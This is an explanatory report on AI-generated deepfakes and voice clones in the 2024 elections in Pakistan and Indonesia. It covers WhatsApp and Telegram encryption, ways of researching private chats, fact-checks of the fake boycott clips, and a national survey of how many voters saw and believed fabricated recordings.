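# AI-generated audio and video on WhatsApp and Telegram in Global South elections, 2024 to 2026

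## How messaging apps carry media, and how researchers can see inside them

People use the messaging apps WhatsApp and Telegram to write to relatives, run neighbourhood groups and follow the news, and political parties use them to reach voters. During the 2024 election campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia, India and South Africa, and around the 2024 and 2026 votes in Bangladesh and Brazil, people also used them to share some synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that an AI model had made or substantially altered. It is hard to establish how much of it reached voters or whether it changed what they did, because much of the traffic runs through private chats that neither the companies nor outside researchers can read, and this privacy also complicates most of the remedies.

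Meta's WhatsApp has three billion users worldwide. India is its biggest market, with 400 million active users in 2024, more than a quarter of the population, according to Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West. People in Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa also use the app for everyday communication.

These apps carry plenty of misleading material made without AI, as well as plenty of AI-made material that misleads nobody. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, such as a video in which a candidate announces her withdrawal from a race she is still contesting. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, such as an audio message that sounds like a party leader reading a text he never recorded. Authorised synthetic media uses a politician's likeness with their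 consent. A party might use it to have its candidate greet voters in a language he does not speak. A voice clone can therefore be a deception or a campaign tool, depending on who ordered it and what listeners know.

To make a cheapfake, someone cuts, mislabels or reuses real footage, which requires no AI. In January 2024 an electrician in Mandi, a town in the Indian Himalayas, saw a Facebook video of riot police dragging young men away. Its Hindi captions described the men as attackers of a Hindu procession in Mumbai. The footage was real but showed police detaining people after a protest in Hyderabad in 2022.

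### From one phone to a family group

The electrician shared the clip in a WhatsApp group where residents look for help with odd jobs. Rest of World found that within ten minutes it had reached groups containing more than 1,700 people in Mandi. Videos that relatives post in family groups spread the same way.

WhatsApp first compresses the video so that it uploads quickly. This has to happen on the sender's phone because WhatsApp's servers never hold a readable copy. The app then encrypts the video, using steps that WhatsApp (2016) described in a white paper it revised in 2020. The phone generates a random key for this one file, scrambles the video with it and uploads the scrambled version to a storage server. It then sends a short encrypted message containing the key, the file's location and a hash, which is a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered.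 The recipient's phone opens the message, downloads the file, checks it against the hash and unscrambles the video.

The first time someone posts in a group, their phone sends each member individually the key material needed to read that person's later messages. After that, the phone encrypts each message once for the whole group, rather than separately for each member, and the server distributes copies it cannot decrypt. Encryption that lets only the sender and the recipients read a message is called end-to-end encryption.

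WhatsApp keeps encrypted media on its servers for up to 30 days, partly to make delivery more efficient when recipients forward it, according to the privacy policy in force since July 2026 (WhatsApp, 2026). The company cannot see what the media shows. However, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward, according to *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, an explainer from the specialist site WABetaInfo. The counter does not record who created the message or who forwarded it. When it reaches five, the app displays a double arrow and the tag "forwarded many times".

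Messages with that tag can be forwarded to only one chat at a time, a limit WhatsApp introduced in April 2020 after a series of looser ones. Before July 2018 a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people, MIT Technology Review reported; WhatsApp began setting limits that month, after mob lynchings in India linked to messages in its groups. In January 2019 it extended a limit of five chats at a time to users everywhere, according to an update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). WhatsApp reported that the limits it set before April 2020 had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. It also limits messages that have already been forwarded once to one group at a time, according to Guiding Tech's consumer guide *Why can't I forward messages on WhatsApp*.

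These rules slow a message's spread but don't stop it. The counter measures the length of a chain of forwards, not how many people have seen the message. If every recipient passed a video to five individual contacts, 780 people would have an untagged copy before the fifth round of forwarding produced the first tagged ones. Anyone can also forward the same message again to another five chats, or copy and paste it instead, as Rest of World found users in Mandi doing to get around the limits.

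Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, measured how often WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag fails. They analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups devoted to politics in Brazil and looked for duplicates of tagged content. About 59% of the duplicates lacked the tag, so a missing tag is weak evidence that a clip is new or rare.

When the tag does appear, it is one of the few clues outsiders have about a message's history. On 11 January 2024, a video satirising the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as the demon king Ravana appeared in an official group of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in Mandi, with the ordinary "forwarded" tag. A day later, Rest of World saw it in a local politician's fan club, now tagged "forwarded many times". Another member posted it there again an hour after that, and it appeared again on 9 February. Nobody outside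 the chats involved could tell where it had been in the meantime.

### What the company can and cannot see

WhatsApp cannot read personal messages or see the photos, videos and voice notes in them, but it acknowledges that it can see which phone numbers belong to a group, along with the group's name, description and picture. It uses this information to ban groups it suspects of abuse. It also collects data on when and how often people use the app and estimates their location. It says it keeps no general log of who messages whom, though it can look this up once it has identified a problem, such as an account sending 1,000 messages a minute. A user who reports a message also sends material to the company's reviewers.

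The encryption does not cover messages to a business that stores its chats with Meta. Meta also receives whatever a user types to its AI assistant, including in a group chat.

Two lawsuits dispute WhatsApp's claim to be end-to-end encrypted. In a class action in early 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta can read nearly everyone's messages, and in May Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026) reported a suit by the state of Texas. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the class action in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* and found no solid evidence in the complaint. He conceded that he could not rule out a secret back door, because WhatsApp does not publish its source code. But encryption happens in the app on the user's phone, and anyone can download and analyze old compiled versions, as researchers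 have done several times. A back door that copied everybody's messages would almost certainly have left traces there. Green discloses that he once consulted for Facebook for about two weeks, but his argument does not depend on trusting him or Meta, and for now it seems more reliable than the allegations.

If the encryption works as described, WhatsApp's servers cannot check a private video for signs that it was made with AI. Any such check would have to run on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. WhatsApp opposes mandatory checks of this kind, usually called "client-side scanning", as well as "traceability", a way to identify a message's original sender.

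### Why "encrypted messaging" misleads

WhatsApp also offers channels, which are one-to-many broadcast feeds without end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp (2025) describes channel posts as public. The company collects them, ordinarily stores them for up to 30 days, and looks for violations using automated classifiers, human reviewers and user reports. It can therefore inspect a deepfake that a party posts in its channel, but not the copy that a follower forwards to a family group.

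European law already treats WhatsApp channels differently from private messages. In January 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, that channels had passed 45 million users in the European Union. Meta must now assess and reduce the risks from channels there, including electoral manipulation, but the rules do not cover private messaging. They also do not apply in the countries where the elections covered here took place.

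Telegram's reputation for secrecy rests mostly on "secret chats", a feature that plays little part in mass circulation. Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* explains that secret chats use end-to-end encryption, while ordinary "cloud chats" are encrypted only between the phone and the company's servers. Secret chats are one-on-one, according to Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption, Secret Chats*. Groups and channels have no end-to-end encryption, a point that the EFF (2022), an American digital rights organisation, had to clarify in its own guidance. A group can have up to 200,000 members and a channel can have unlimited subscribers, according to *Telegram privacy explained*, a guide by the security company ESET. Green argued in *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) that many people use Telegram more like a social network than a private messenger.

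| | End-to-end encryption? | Can the company read the posts? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp private chats and groups | Yes | No, unless a user reports them |
| WhatsApp channels | No | Yes |
| Telegram secret chats (two people) | Yes | No |
| Telegram groups and channels | No | Yes |

The phrase "encrypted messaging" covers both places where the operator could label or remove a fake and places where it could not. It can also mislead, because encrypted content does not always stay private. Fabrício Benevenuto, a Brazilian computer scientist who studies WhatsApp, told Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, that a conversation is no longer private in any useful sense once everyone has forwarded it and the whole network knows it. Encryption stops the company from reading messages, but a journalist or researcher who is a member of the group can still read them.

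### Five ways of looking in

When a news report calls a clip "viral on WhatsApp", the only documented copies are often from Facebook, X or TikTok, so it is worth asking who saw it on WhatsApp. Researchers get evidence from inside the apps in five ways, each with its own bias.

Fact-checkers' files are the easiest to consult. They can establish that a fake existed and, if the checker recorded it, where it circulated. They are a poor guide to how common fakes are, because fact-checkers pick items that look important and that they can check. In *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) compared over 100,000 images from Brazilian fact-checking sites and about 20,000 from Indian ones with images from public WhatsApp groups. They used perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints even after someone crops one or adds text. With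 this method, web searches and, for India, labelling by journalists, they identified 135 false images around Brazil's 2018 election and 897 around India's in 2019. They could not say how many other false images no agency had checked or how many their matching had missed.

A tipline is a messaging account to which users forward suspect content for fact-checkers to examine. Its advantage is that it receives material directly from private chats, but that material comes only from people who know the tipline exists and already have doubts. It might therefore never receive a deepfake that fools everyone who gets it.

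Surveys can reach people who would never contact a fact-checker, and a well-drawn sample can represent a whole electorate. But surveys record only what people remember and believe. A respondent who reports seeing a deepfake may have seen a cheapfake, or a genuine recording that a politician dismissed as fake, and someone who was fooled by a deepfake will say he saw none.

Data donation gets researchers closest to seeing what circulates in family groups. Users consent to share anonymised content from their own chats, as people in India did for a study in 2024. The sample is biased because users choose whether to take part and which chats to share, and those with embarrassing or extreme content on their phones have good reason to decline.

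The fifth method is to join public groups, whose administrators post invitation links on the open web. Researchers collect the links, join with a research account and save what arrives. Javed, Shuja and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan*, gathered 60,202 messages from 227 political groups this way. WhatsApp had deleted 14% of the media files before the team could download them. Video made up 18.6% of the messages and audio 4.5%, but the team analysed only text and images. Reis and colleagues studied only images. Much of the older research also leaves out audio and video, which matters for any question about voice clones or fake videos.

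Public political groups are also an unusual sample, because their members chose to hear about politics from strangers. Family groups may carry far less political content. But many people belong to public political groups: Javed and colleagues cite surveys in India and Brazil in which at least one in six WhatsApp users did.

### The baseline from India's 2019 election

The best-known measurement from before AI image generators spread used this fifth method. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), Garimella and Eckles joined more than 5,000 Indian political groups and collected over 5 million messages, including 1.6 million images, between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that covered the national election. Three journalists examined 2,500 of the images: 500 drawn at random and the 2,000 shared most.

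About 13% of a random sample of images shared in these groups were known misinformation. The true figure is probably higher, because the journalists could not classify roughly 42% of shares without further checking. Among the most-shared images, the rate was 26%, so studying only viral content will produce a much higher estimate than sampling all images.

Nearly all of this misinformation was simple to make. Old pictures shown out of context made up about 34% of it, memes with false quotations or statistics 30%, and photoshopped images 10%. AI-made images did not appear as a category. The AI-made election fakes of 2024 therefore entered groups where cheapfakes were already common, so a count of them is of little use without a count of the other misinformation.

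The 13% figure applies to images in the public groups that Garimella and Eckles could find. About 24% of the groups in their sample were BJP groups or unofficial religious groups that loosely supported the party, while 5% were groups for the opposition Congress party. There is no directory of WhatsApp groups, so they could not tell how closely this reflected the real balance. They did not assess videos, which made up 17% of the messages. They also trained software to recognise misinformation from the content of an image. Its accuracy reached 95% in some tests but fell as low as 55%, barely better than chance, when the test images came from a different period than the training images.

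## The cloned voice of a jailed leader in Pakistan's February 2024 election

Pakistan held a general election on 8 February 2024 while Imran Khan, its best-known opposition politician, was in prison. Khan, a former cricket captain, became prime minister in 2018 and lost office in a no-confidence vote in April 2022. He had been in jail since August 2023 and could not run. Shortly before the election, courts sentenced him to a further 14, ten and seven years in three separate cases.

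His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), had also lost its ballot symbol, a cricket bat. The election commission withheld the bat because it found fault with the party's internal elections, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 13 January. PTI's candidates had to run as independents, each with a different symbol, such as a flamingo or a parachute. Election observers heard concerns that this would hurt illiterate voters in particular, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth observers urge Pakistan citizens to exercise patience*. Supporters could find out which independent was theirs by sending their constituency number to a chatbot on Khan's Facebook page. They depended on messages from the party more than voters usually do, which gave forgers a reason to imitate those messages.

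PTI could not campaign normally either. The Commonwealth Observer Group's *Pakistan General Election 8 February 2024* (2025) describes arrests of party members, raids on their homes and closures of party offices. The observers learned that broadcasters could not, in practice, say Khan's name on air. The party therefore moved its rallies online and used AI to clone his voice.

### A speech made from prison notes

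Khan's cloned voice was first used at a virtual rally on 17 December 2023. PTI said he passed a shorthand script to his lawyers and someone expanded it into his rhetorical style. The party then used a tool from the AI company ElevenLabs that can clone a voice from recordings and make it read any text. In a post reproduced by the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV, the party's social media chief, Jibran Ilyas, thanked a colleague for staying up 36 hours to finish the job.

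The result was a four-minute speech, which the party played over an AI-generated image of Khan at the end of a five-hour live stream. Real clips of his old speeches came before and after it. A caption occasionally identified the sound as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes", according to International Business Times UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan*. More than a million people watched the event on social media, the Associated Press reported in Newsday, even though the monitoring group NetBlocks detected disruptions to social media in Pakistan that day. NetBlocks detected further disruptions on 7 and 20 January, during other PTI online events.

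Accounts differ on how much of the text was Khan's own. The Associated Press reported that he wrote the speech, while DW, the German broadcaster, reported that lawyers fleshed out his script. PTI said Khan had approved the content, according to Freedom House's *Pakistan at the Polls*. He had almost no contact with the outside world, so the public had to take the party's word that he had authorised the synthetic speech.

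Khan's cloned voice was used again after the vote, on 9 or 10 February depending on the account. According to The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024), the voice claimed victory in a video about a minute long, which showed old pictures and footage of Khan and carried a disclaimer about its AI origins. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, quoted the speech as claiming a two-thirds majority. Official results gave PTI-backed candidates a little over a third of the contested seats. The disclaimer identified the voice as AI-generated but did not help viewers judge the claim.

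Before Khan, a candidate in Delhi had used an authorised AI likeness in 2020, apparently without a clear label. Indian parties used the technique again in 2024. PTI disclosed its use of AI more openly, but it did so in an on-screen caption, which would have been lost when anyone forwarded only the audio, for instance as a WhatsApp voice note.

### The boycott fakes of 7 and 8 February

Late in the evening of 7 February, an audio clip of a voice purporting to be Khan's appeared on X. The speaker complained, accurately, that the authorities had confiscated PTI's symbol and were arresting its workers, then announced that the party would boycott the next day's election because there was no hope of justice.

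Fact-checkers differed in how sure they were that AI had made the clip of Imran Khan announcing an election boycott. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, could not test the clip and called it "likely" AI-generated. For *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* (Gandhi, 2024), the Indian fact-checker BOOM ran part of it through a commercial detector, which put the chance of an AI voice at only 59%. *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (Logically Facts, 2024) has the best evidence. An audio forensics expert, Tanmay Srivastava, found white noise that someone had apparently added afterwards, flat intonation and mechanical "s" and "t" sounds. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur tested the clip with four detection models. Two gave scores above 0.9 and one gave the maximum of 1.

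Together these findings make an AI origin very likely. But PTI also used an AI clone of Khan's voice, which The New York Times described as "slightly robotic". After two months of official messages in that voice, supporters could not dismiss the boycott call just because it sounded artificial. A perfect detector would have flagged both voices, so to tell them apart, listeners needed to know whether the party had released the recording.

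The altered videos were easier to expose, because fact-checkers could look for the original footage. Muhammad Basharat Raja, a PTI-backed candidate, had posted a three-minute video on 1 February about the harassment of his campaign. Soch Fact Check found the original with an Urdu keyword search and compared it with the version circulating on 7 February. The two matched until 2 minutes 28 seconds, when the voice changed and "Raja" said he was boycotting the vote on Khan's instructions.

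The forger replaced the whole soundtrack in a video of Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior PTI vice-president. Soch Fact Check noticed that the words did not match his lip movements, then searched for other footage of him in the same clothes. It rejected one close match because his hands were in a different position and found the source on a television channel's YouTube page. In that video, from 29 January, Marwat asked people to vote for a fellow candidate. Goel (2024), writing for Logically Facts, confirmed the match from his head movements.

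The video of Naeem Panjutha, one of Khan's lawyers, used footage from the end of December in which he complained about the rejection of his nomination papers. Soch Fact Check found that the new audio was completely out of sync. The clip came from an X account whose name matched his except for one missing letter. That account had two followers, while his real one had more than 266,900.

For the Marwat and Panjutha videos, this evidence proves that someone replaced the sound, but a human mimic rather than a machine could have produced the new voice. Soch Fact Check therefore concluded that the Marwat video was "likely" altered with AI and that Panjutha's was "doctored or could be a deepfake".

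A fifth fake showed Yasmin Rashid, who was running against the former prime minister Nawaz Sharif. She was in police custody in a hospital and, unlike Raja, could not film a denial. Soch Fact Check judged the video AI-generated because the area around her mouth was blurred and the voice did not match hers in an earlier interview.

| Fake | Earliest reported denials | Where fact-checkers or reporters saw it |
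|---|---|---|
| Khan audio | PTI, on X, 7 February, soon after the clip appeared | X (172,200 views for one post), Facebook |
| Raja video | Raja, by video on X, 7 February | X (nearly 130,000 views for one post), Facebook |
| Marwat video | A PTI official, 8 February; Marwat also denied a boycott on X | X (477,700 views for one post), Facebook, including public groups |
| Panjutha video | PTI's general denial of a boycott, 7 February | X (about 200 views for one post), Facebook |
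| Rashid video | PTI's general denial of a boycott, 7 February | X (more than 143,000 views), Facebook |

The fakes also reinforced one another. Captions on the Marwat video described it as his response to Khan's call, and one caption said five major candidates had now boycotted the election. Seeing candidates appear to obey the call might have made the audio more credible to supporters who doubted it.

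### The fakes that reporters found on WhatsApp

None of these fact-checks documents a copy on WhatsApp. Reporters did trace one video to WhatsApp groups, but it shows no sign of AI. A man claiming to be Rana Atif, a PTI-backed candidate, announced that he was joining Sharif's party, the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz (PML-N). Samaa TV reported that he was a different man using Atif's name. Soon after the video spread, Atif responded with his own on Facebook and TikTok. A post on X exposing the impostor is dated 11 February, after the vote. Such a defection would have been plausible then, because winning independents had three days from the official notification of results to join a party.

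Another forgery, an image of a supposed PTI notice dated 6 February, appeared on WhatsApp before the vote. The notice cancelled the nominations of two candidates in Attock. It also shows no sign of AI. PTI denied it the same day, according to Soch Fact Check's *Notification implying PTI changed official candidates in Attock is fake*, but it was on Facebook and X by the 7th.

The AI fakes may still have spread in private chats, where fact-checkers could not see them. Anyone could have saved the Khan audio and sent it to a family group, so it plausibly circulated there, though this is undocumented.

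### Why a false withdrawal is a distinct threat

Most election fakes try to change what voters think of a candidate. In Slovakia in 2023, for example, a fake recording of a party leader discussing election fraud came out less than 48 hours before the polls opened, DW reported. A false withdrawal instead gives the candidate's existing supporters a reason to stay at home, and the most loyal may be the most willing to obey. Forgers used the same tactic against independent candidates in Bangladesh a month before Pakistan voted.

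The timing matters because people cannot vote after the polls close. A supporter who learns at six in the evening that the boycott was a hoax has usually lost the chance to vote, whereas someone who believes a smear for three days can still change their mind. Even a person who suspects the message is fake may stay at home if they expect everyone else to believe it.

The story was also believable in Pakistan. Zulfi Bukhari, a PTI leader, told Logically Facts that in any other country a party in PTI's position would have boycotted the election. Marwat himself had briefly called off the party's campaign in Sindh province in January.

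However, a false withdrawal is easier to refute than a rumour about secret corruption, because the party knows the truth and can announce it at once. PTI did so within hours, without waiting for anyone to analyse the audio. Khan's account also posted a genuine video, recorded before his arrest, in which he urged people to vote. BOOM published its check of the Khan audio on 9 February, and Logically Facts published its check of the Marwat video the same day, after voting had ended.

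This kind of fake does not require AI either. Someone posted 2007 footage of Nawaz Sharif on TikTok as if it were new, according to *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. In the footage, he promised to boycott an election under military rule. AI made it possible to use the method against politicians who had never made such a promise.

### Polling day without mobile phones

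A quick denial helps only if it reaches the people who heard the fake. On 7 February, bombs near candidates' offices killed at least 28 people in Balochistan province. Before voting began the next morning, the interior ministry suspended mobile phone services across the country, citing security. Freedom House reports that the authorities had never done this on the day of a nationwide general election, and that access to social media platforms also went down. Voters could not reach the election commission's text-message service.

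The shutdown must have slowed both the fakes and the corrections. But the Khan audio had appeared the night before, so a supporter who heard it then and missed PTI's denial might have been unable to check it on a phone the next day. At 3.42 pm, with polls due to close at five, the PTI leader Hammad Azhar posted a video on X telling supporters how to vote and guard the count, but anyone who relied on mobile data could not watch it. Supporters could still learn the truth from neighbours, over a landline or at a polling station, where PTI's candidates remained on the ballot.

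### What the result can and cannot show

PTI-backed independents won more seats than any party. *Pakistan*, an election summary by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, gives them 97 of 265 seats, while Soch Fact Check, citing Reuters, gives 93 of 264. The boycott fakes therefore did not prevent PTI from coming first, but they may have lost it votes, or even seats in close races.

Turnout fell from 50.14% in 2018 to 47.6%. A successful boycott hoax would have lowered turnout, but the bombings, the shutdown, the arrests and the missing bat symbol could all have done the same. The documented views on X are also too few to explain much of the fall. The most-viewed posts described here, including a second copy of the Marwat video, had about a million views in total. Even if every view came from a different voter, that is less than 1% of the 128 million eligible voters. Many of the views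 probably did not come from PTI supporters, since one widely seen caption mocked Khan for running away from defeat. The fakes might have spread much further on Facebook and WhatsApp, but there are no comparable figures for either.

Researchers cannot estimate the effect because they don't know how many PTI supporters heard the boycott call before voting, how many still believed it on polling day and how many of those would otherwise have voted. Comparing turnout between constituencies would not help much, since the Khan audio was aimed at the whole country and there is no obvious unexposed group. The official figures are also unreliable. The Commonwealth Observer Group reviewed documents that appeared to show altered vote totals and turnout figures in some cases, and found that the shutdown had made manipulation easier by forcing officials to send results by hand.

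The benefit of the authorised clone is just as uncertain. Analysts predicted in December that it would help PTI, and the party then did better than most had expected, but its jailed leader's large following and its strong online organisation may also have helped. The observers' main concern was the loss of the bat symbol, though they also recommended that the election commission and the parties add AI and deepfakes to the campaign code of conduct.

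## Fabricated recordings and a national voter survey in Indonesia's February 2024 election

Six days after Pakistan voted, Indonesia held presidential and legislative elections with more than 204 million eligible voters. Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general, won the presidency in one round against Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java. Fabricated recordings of politicians circulated before this vote too, but for Indonesia there is an estimate of how many people came across them. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reported on a survey in which interviewers played two of the recordings to a national sample of voters shortly before polling day.

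### A dead president asks for votes

On 6 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a video on Instagram and X in which the former president Suharto asks Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto founded the party, ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cites an Indonesian news report that Golkar made the video itself. The party stood to gain in the legislative vote, and Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law, whom Golkar supported for president, stood to gain less directly.

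The three-minute video uses clones of Suharto's face and voice. It had over 4.7 million views on X, and copies also appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, Chen reported for CNN in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*. Aksa said the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were.

Suharto could not consent to the video, so it is a deepfake rather than authorised synthetic media, as are some of the recreations of dead politicians that Indian parties used later that year. Imran Khan's party, by contrast, could claim that he had approved his cloned speeches. Golkar probably did not expect anyone to take the video for a real speech, since it praises Joko Widodo, the outgoing president, who took office six years after Suharto died. Yet *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Fulcrum commentary that Wihardja co-wrote,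 reports that 14.5% of the survey's respondents thought the speech was authentic. Some of them may have taken it for an old recording.

### A scolding and a speech in Arabic

Later in January, a video appeared on social media in which a voice that sounded like Surya Paloh's scolded Anies. Paloh chairs NasDem, one of the parties that backed Anies for president. The voice complains that Anies is always at the bottom of the polls and that the party leaders have a headache. A second voice, supposedly Anies, replies that he has tried his best.

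Nobody has established who made the recording. It could have helped either of Anies's rivals, and Muhtadi and Wihardja think the forger wanted to portray him as Paloh's puppet. Rayda (2024) reported for the broadcaster CNA, in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, that all three campaigns denied using AI to spread disinformation. Experts found that the voices resembled the real ones but that the wording, pronunciation and phrasing were out of character. This is good evidence that the recording was fake but weaker evidence that it was made with AI, since a human mimic might make the same mistakes. Anies blamed AI, warning a rally on 23 January that it could generate audio that seemed real.

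In early November 2023, a flattering TikTok video showed Prabowo speaking fluent Arabic, a language he does not speak. Its caption claimed that it had not been edited with AI. Central Java's communications office, Diskominfo Jateng, traced the footage in its daily hoax bulletin, *09 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023), drawing on a fact-check by the news site Kompas. It came from a speech Prabowo gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry on 2 November. The uploader's identity is unknown. A similar video of Anies appeared at about the same time, also without a label, according to Astro Awani.

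Most Indonesians are Muslims, and the disinformation researcher Nuurrianti Jalli told The Conversation that people think fluent Arabic reflects well on a Muslim leader. A fake like this is hard for regulators to act against because Indonesian election law forbids attacks on opponents, and this video contained none. The law was also hard to apply to the Paloh recording, because officials would have had to prove that its makers had direct links to a campaign. However, Indonesia also has general laws against libel and disinformation.

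The bulletin that exposed the Arabic speech also covered a YouTube video falsely claiming that Prabowo had dropped out of the race, a kind of claim that forgers also used in Pakistan. To make this cheapfake, someone joined real clips together and added a narrator reading a news article that did not say he had withdrawn.

### Prabowo as a cartoon

Prabowo's own campaign used AI to depict the 72-year-old candidate as a chubby, cheerful cartoon character that supporters called "gemoy", meaning adorable. The campaign put the character on banners, posters, T-shirts and billboards, and admitted after public criticism that it had used AI. It also offered a tool that generated pictures of supporters posing with Prabowo and his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, who is Widodo's son.

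The cartoon was authorised synthetic media, and nobody could have mistaken it for a photograph. Its effect is unknown, but it may have influenced more voters than the fakes did. Critics associate Prabowo's military career with human rights abuses, and the cartoon gave young voters a gentler picture of him. It made no factual claim that a fact-checker could refute. Ismail Fahmi, a social media analyst, told Rayda before the vote that people had liked the image at first but soured on it after seeing Prabowo lose his temper in the debates. Prabowo won by a landslide, which casts some doubt on how much that reaction mattered but doesn't show that the cartoon won him votes.

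### What is known about WhatsApp

There is little evidence that these recordings circulated on WhatsApp. Rayda wrote that the Suharto, Paloh and Arabic clips had collected "countless shares through popular messaging platforms", but did not name the platforms or give a count. Rayda also reported that an earlier video, in which Widodo appeared to speak Mandarin, spread on messaging services after the original upload disappeared from YouTube. The documented copies of the Suharto video were on public social networks, and the Arabic speech appeared on TikTok. The evidence about the cartoon concerns TikTok and printed or broadcast advertising.

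The communications ministry's count of election disinformation does not list WhatsApp, probably because the ministry could not search private chats. By 2 January 2024 it had identified 2,882 pieces, according to figures reproduced in *Social media and disinformation for candidates* (Subekti, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025). Facebook accounted for 1,325 and X for 947, with the rest on TikTok, Instagram, Snack Video and YouTube.

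Officials did name WhatsApp when they knew that a hoax had circulated there. Diskominfo Jateng's *2 Februari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024) listed a false WhatsApp voice message about votes for Anies, but did not attribute it to AI. The best-documented use of AI on WhatsApp in this campaign was an openly run text chatbot. Chen reported that Anies's campaign used it to answer questions about his policies, although his team had told Rayda that it did not use AI in the campaign.

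### The survey

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, ran the survey with the Indonesian pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers spoke face to face with 2,020 people across 34 provinces, selected at random in stages, starting with villages. They interviewed 1,919 of them twice, first from 17 to 27 November 2023, before the official campaign, and again from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end.

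In both rounds, respondents rated their likelihood of voting for each candidate from 0 to 10. In the second round, interviewers played everyone the Paloh recording and the Arabic speech. After each clip, they asked whether the respondent had seen it before and whether the conversation or speech had really taken place.

| Share of all respondents | Paloh scolds Anies | Prabowo speaks Arabic |
|---|---|---|
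| Had seen or heard it before | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| Thought it really happened | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| Doubted it | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| Did not know or did not answer whether it happened | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Fewer people had come across the flattering fake, a speech in Arabic, but more believed it. The survey cannot show why. The speech might have seemed more plausible than a recording of a party leader humiliating his candidate, or the clip might have been better made.

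These figures are shares of the whole sample, so they include people who might have seen a clip in a private chat, which counts of public posts miss. But the questions about the clips did not cover where respondents had seen them. Someone who saw the Paloh video in a television report debunking it could truthfully answer yes, as could someone who received it on WhatsApp.

### Who had seen the clips and who believed them

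Muhtadi and Wihardja used the survey to look for selective exposure and selective belief. Selective exposure means that a candidate's supporters seek out material that fits their views and avoid material that does not. Selective belief means that people accept or reject the claims they encounter according to their partisan loyalties.

To test for both, they calculated odds ratios. The odds of believing a clip are the number of people who believe it divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio shows how those odds change with each one-point rise in a respondent's likelihood of voting for a candidate on the ten-point scale, holding age, gender, income, education and religion constant. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. A ratio of 0.95 would mean that each extra point reduced the odds by 5%, making them about 40% lower for someone certain to vote for the candidate than for someone who rated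 their likelihood at zero. All the ratios in the paper's charts lie between 0.8 and 1.2 per point.

The evidence for selective exposure was weak. Respondents who leaned towards Ganjar were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech, a difference that was statistically significant at the 95% level. No candidate's supporters were significantly more or less likely to have come across the Paloh recording.

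Belief was somewhat more closely related to which candidate people supported. The more inclined people were to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe the recording that humiliated him, again at the 95% level. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also seemed less likely to believe the recording of Prabowo speaking Arabic, but only at the 85% level, which most researchers would not count as a finding. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe it. If anything, loyalty made people more skeptical of fakes that could hurt their candidate's chances, but did not make them more likely to believe fakes that could help him.

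Only two of these twelve comparisons (three candidates, two clips, and exposure and belief for each) met the 95% standard. If all twelve were independent and no real relationship existed, chance would still produce at least one such result nearly half the time. The Anies result is more credible than that implies, because the researchers had predicted it and it persisted when they used voting intentions from February instead. But it doesn't prove bias, because Anies's supporters may have been more likely to hear his denial, and they were right to disbelieve the recording.

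The voting intentions recorded in February produced stronger results overall, with Prabowo's supporters more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic speech, all significant at the 95% level. But respondents gave those intentions in the same interview as their answers about the clips, so a person might have come to support Prabowo because of the video. Muhtadi and Wihardja relied mainly on the November intentions to rule this out. This works for the Paloh recording, which surfaced in January, but not for the Arabic speech, which was on TikTok by 9 November, more than a week before the first interviews.

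### Ordinary political claims

Partisanship was easier to detect in responses to seven claims that did not depend on AI. Belief in each varied significantly with support for at least one candidate. For instance, Anies's supporters were less likely to believe a false story linking him to a corruption case and more likely to believe a false story that Gibran had bought a fake degree.

The best-known example was the claim that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that allowed Gibran to run. The chief justice was Gibran's uncle. The survey found that 48% of respondents had heard the claim, about twice as many as had encountered the Paloh recording, and about 31% believed it. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe it, and Prabowo's supporters were less likely.

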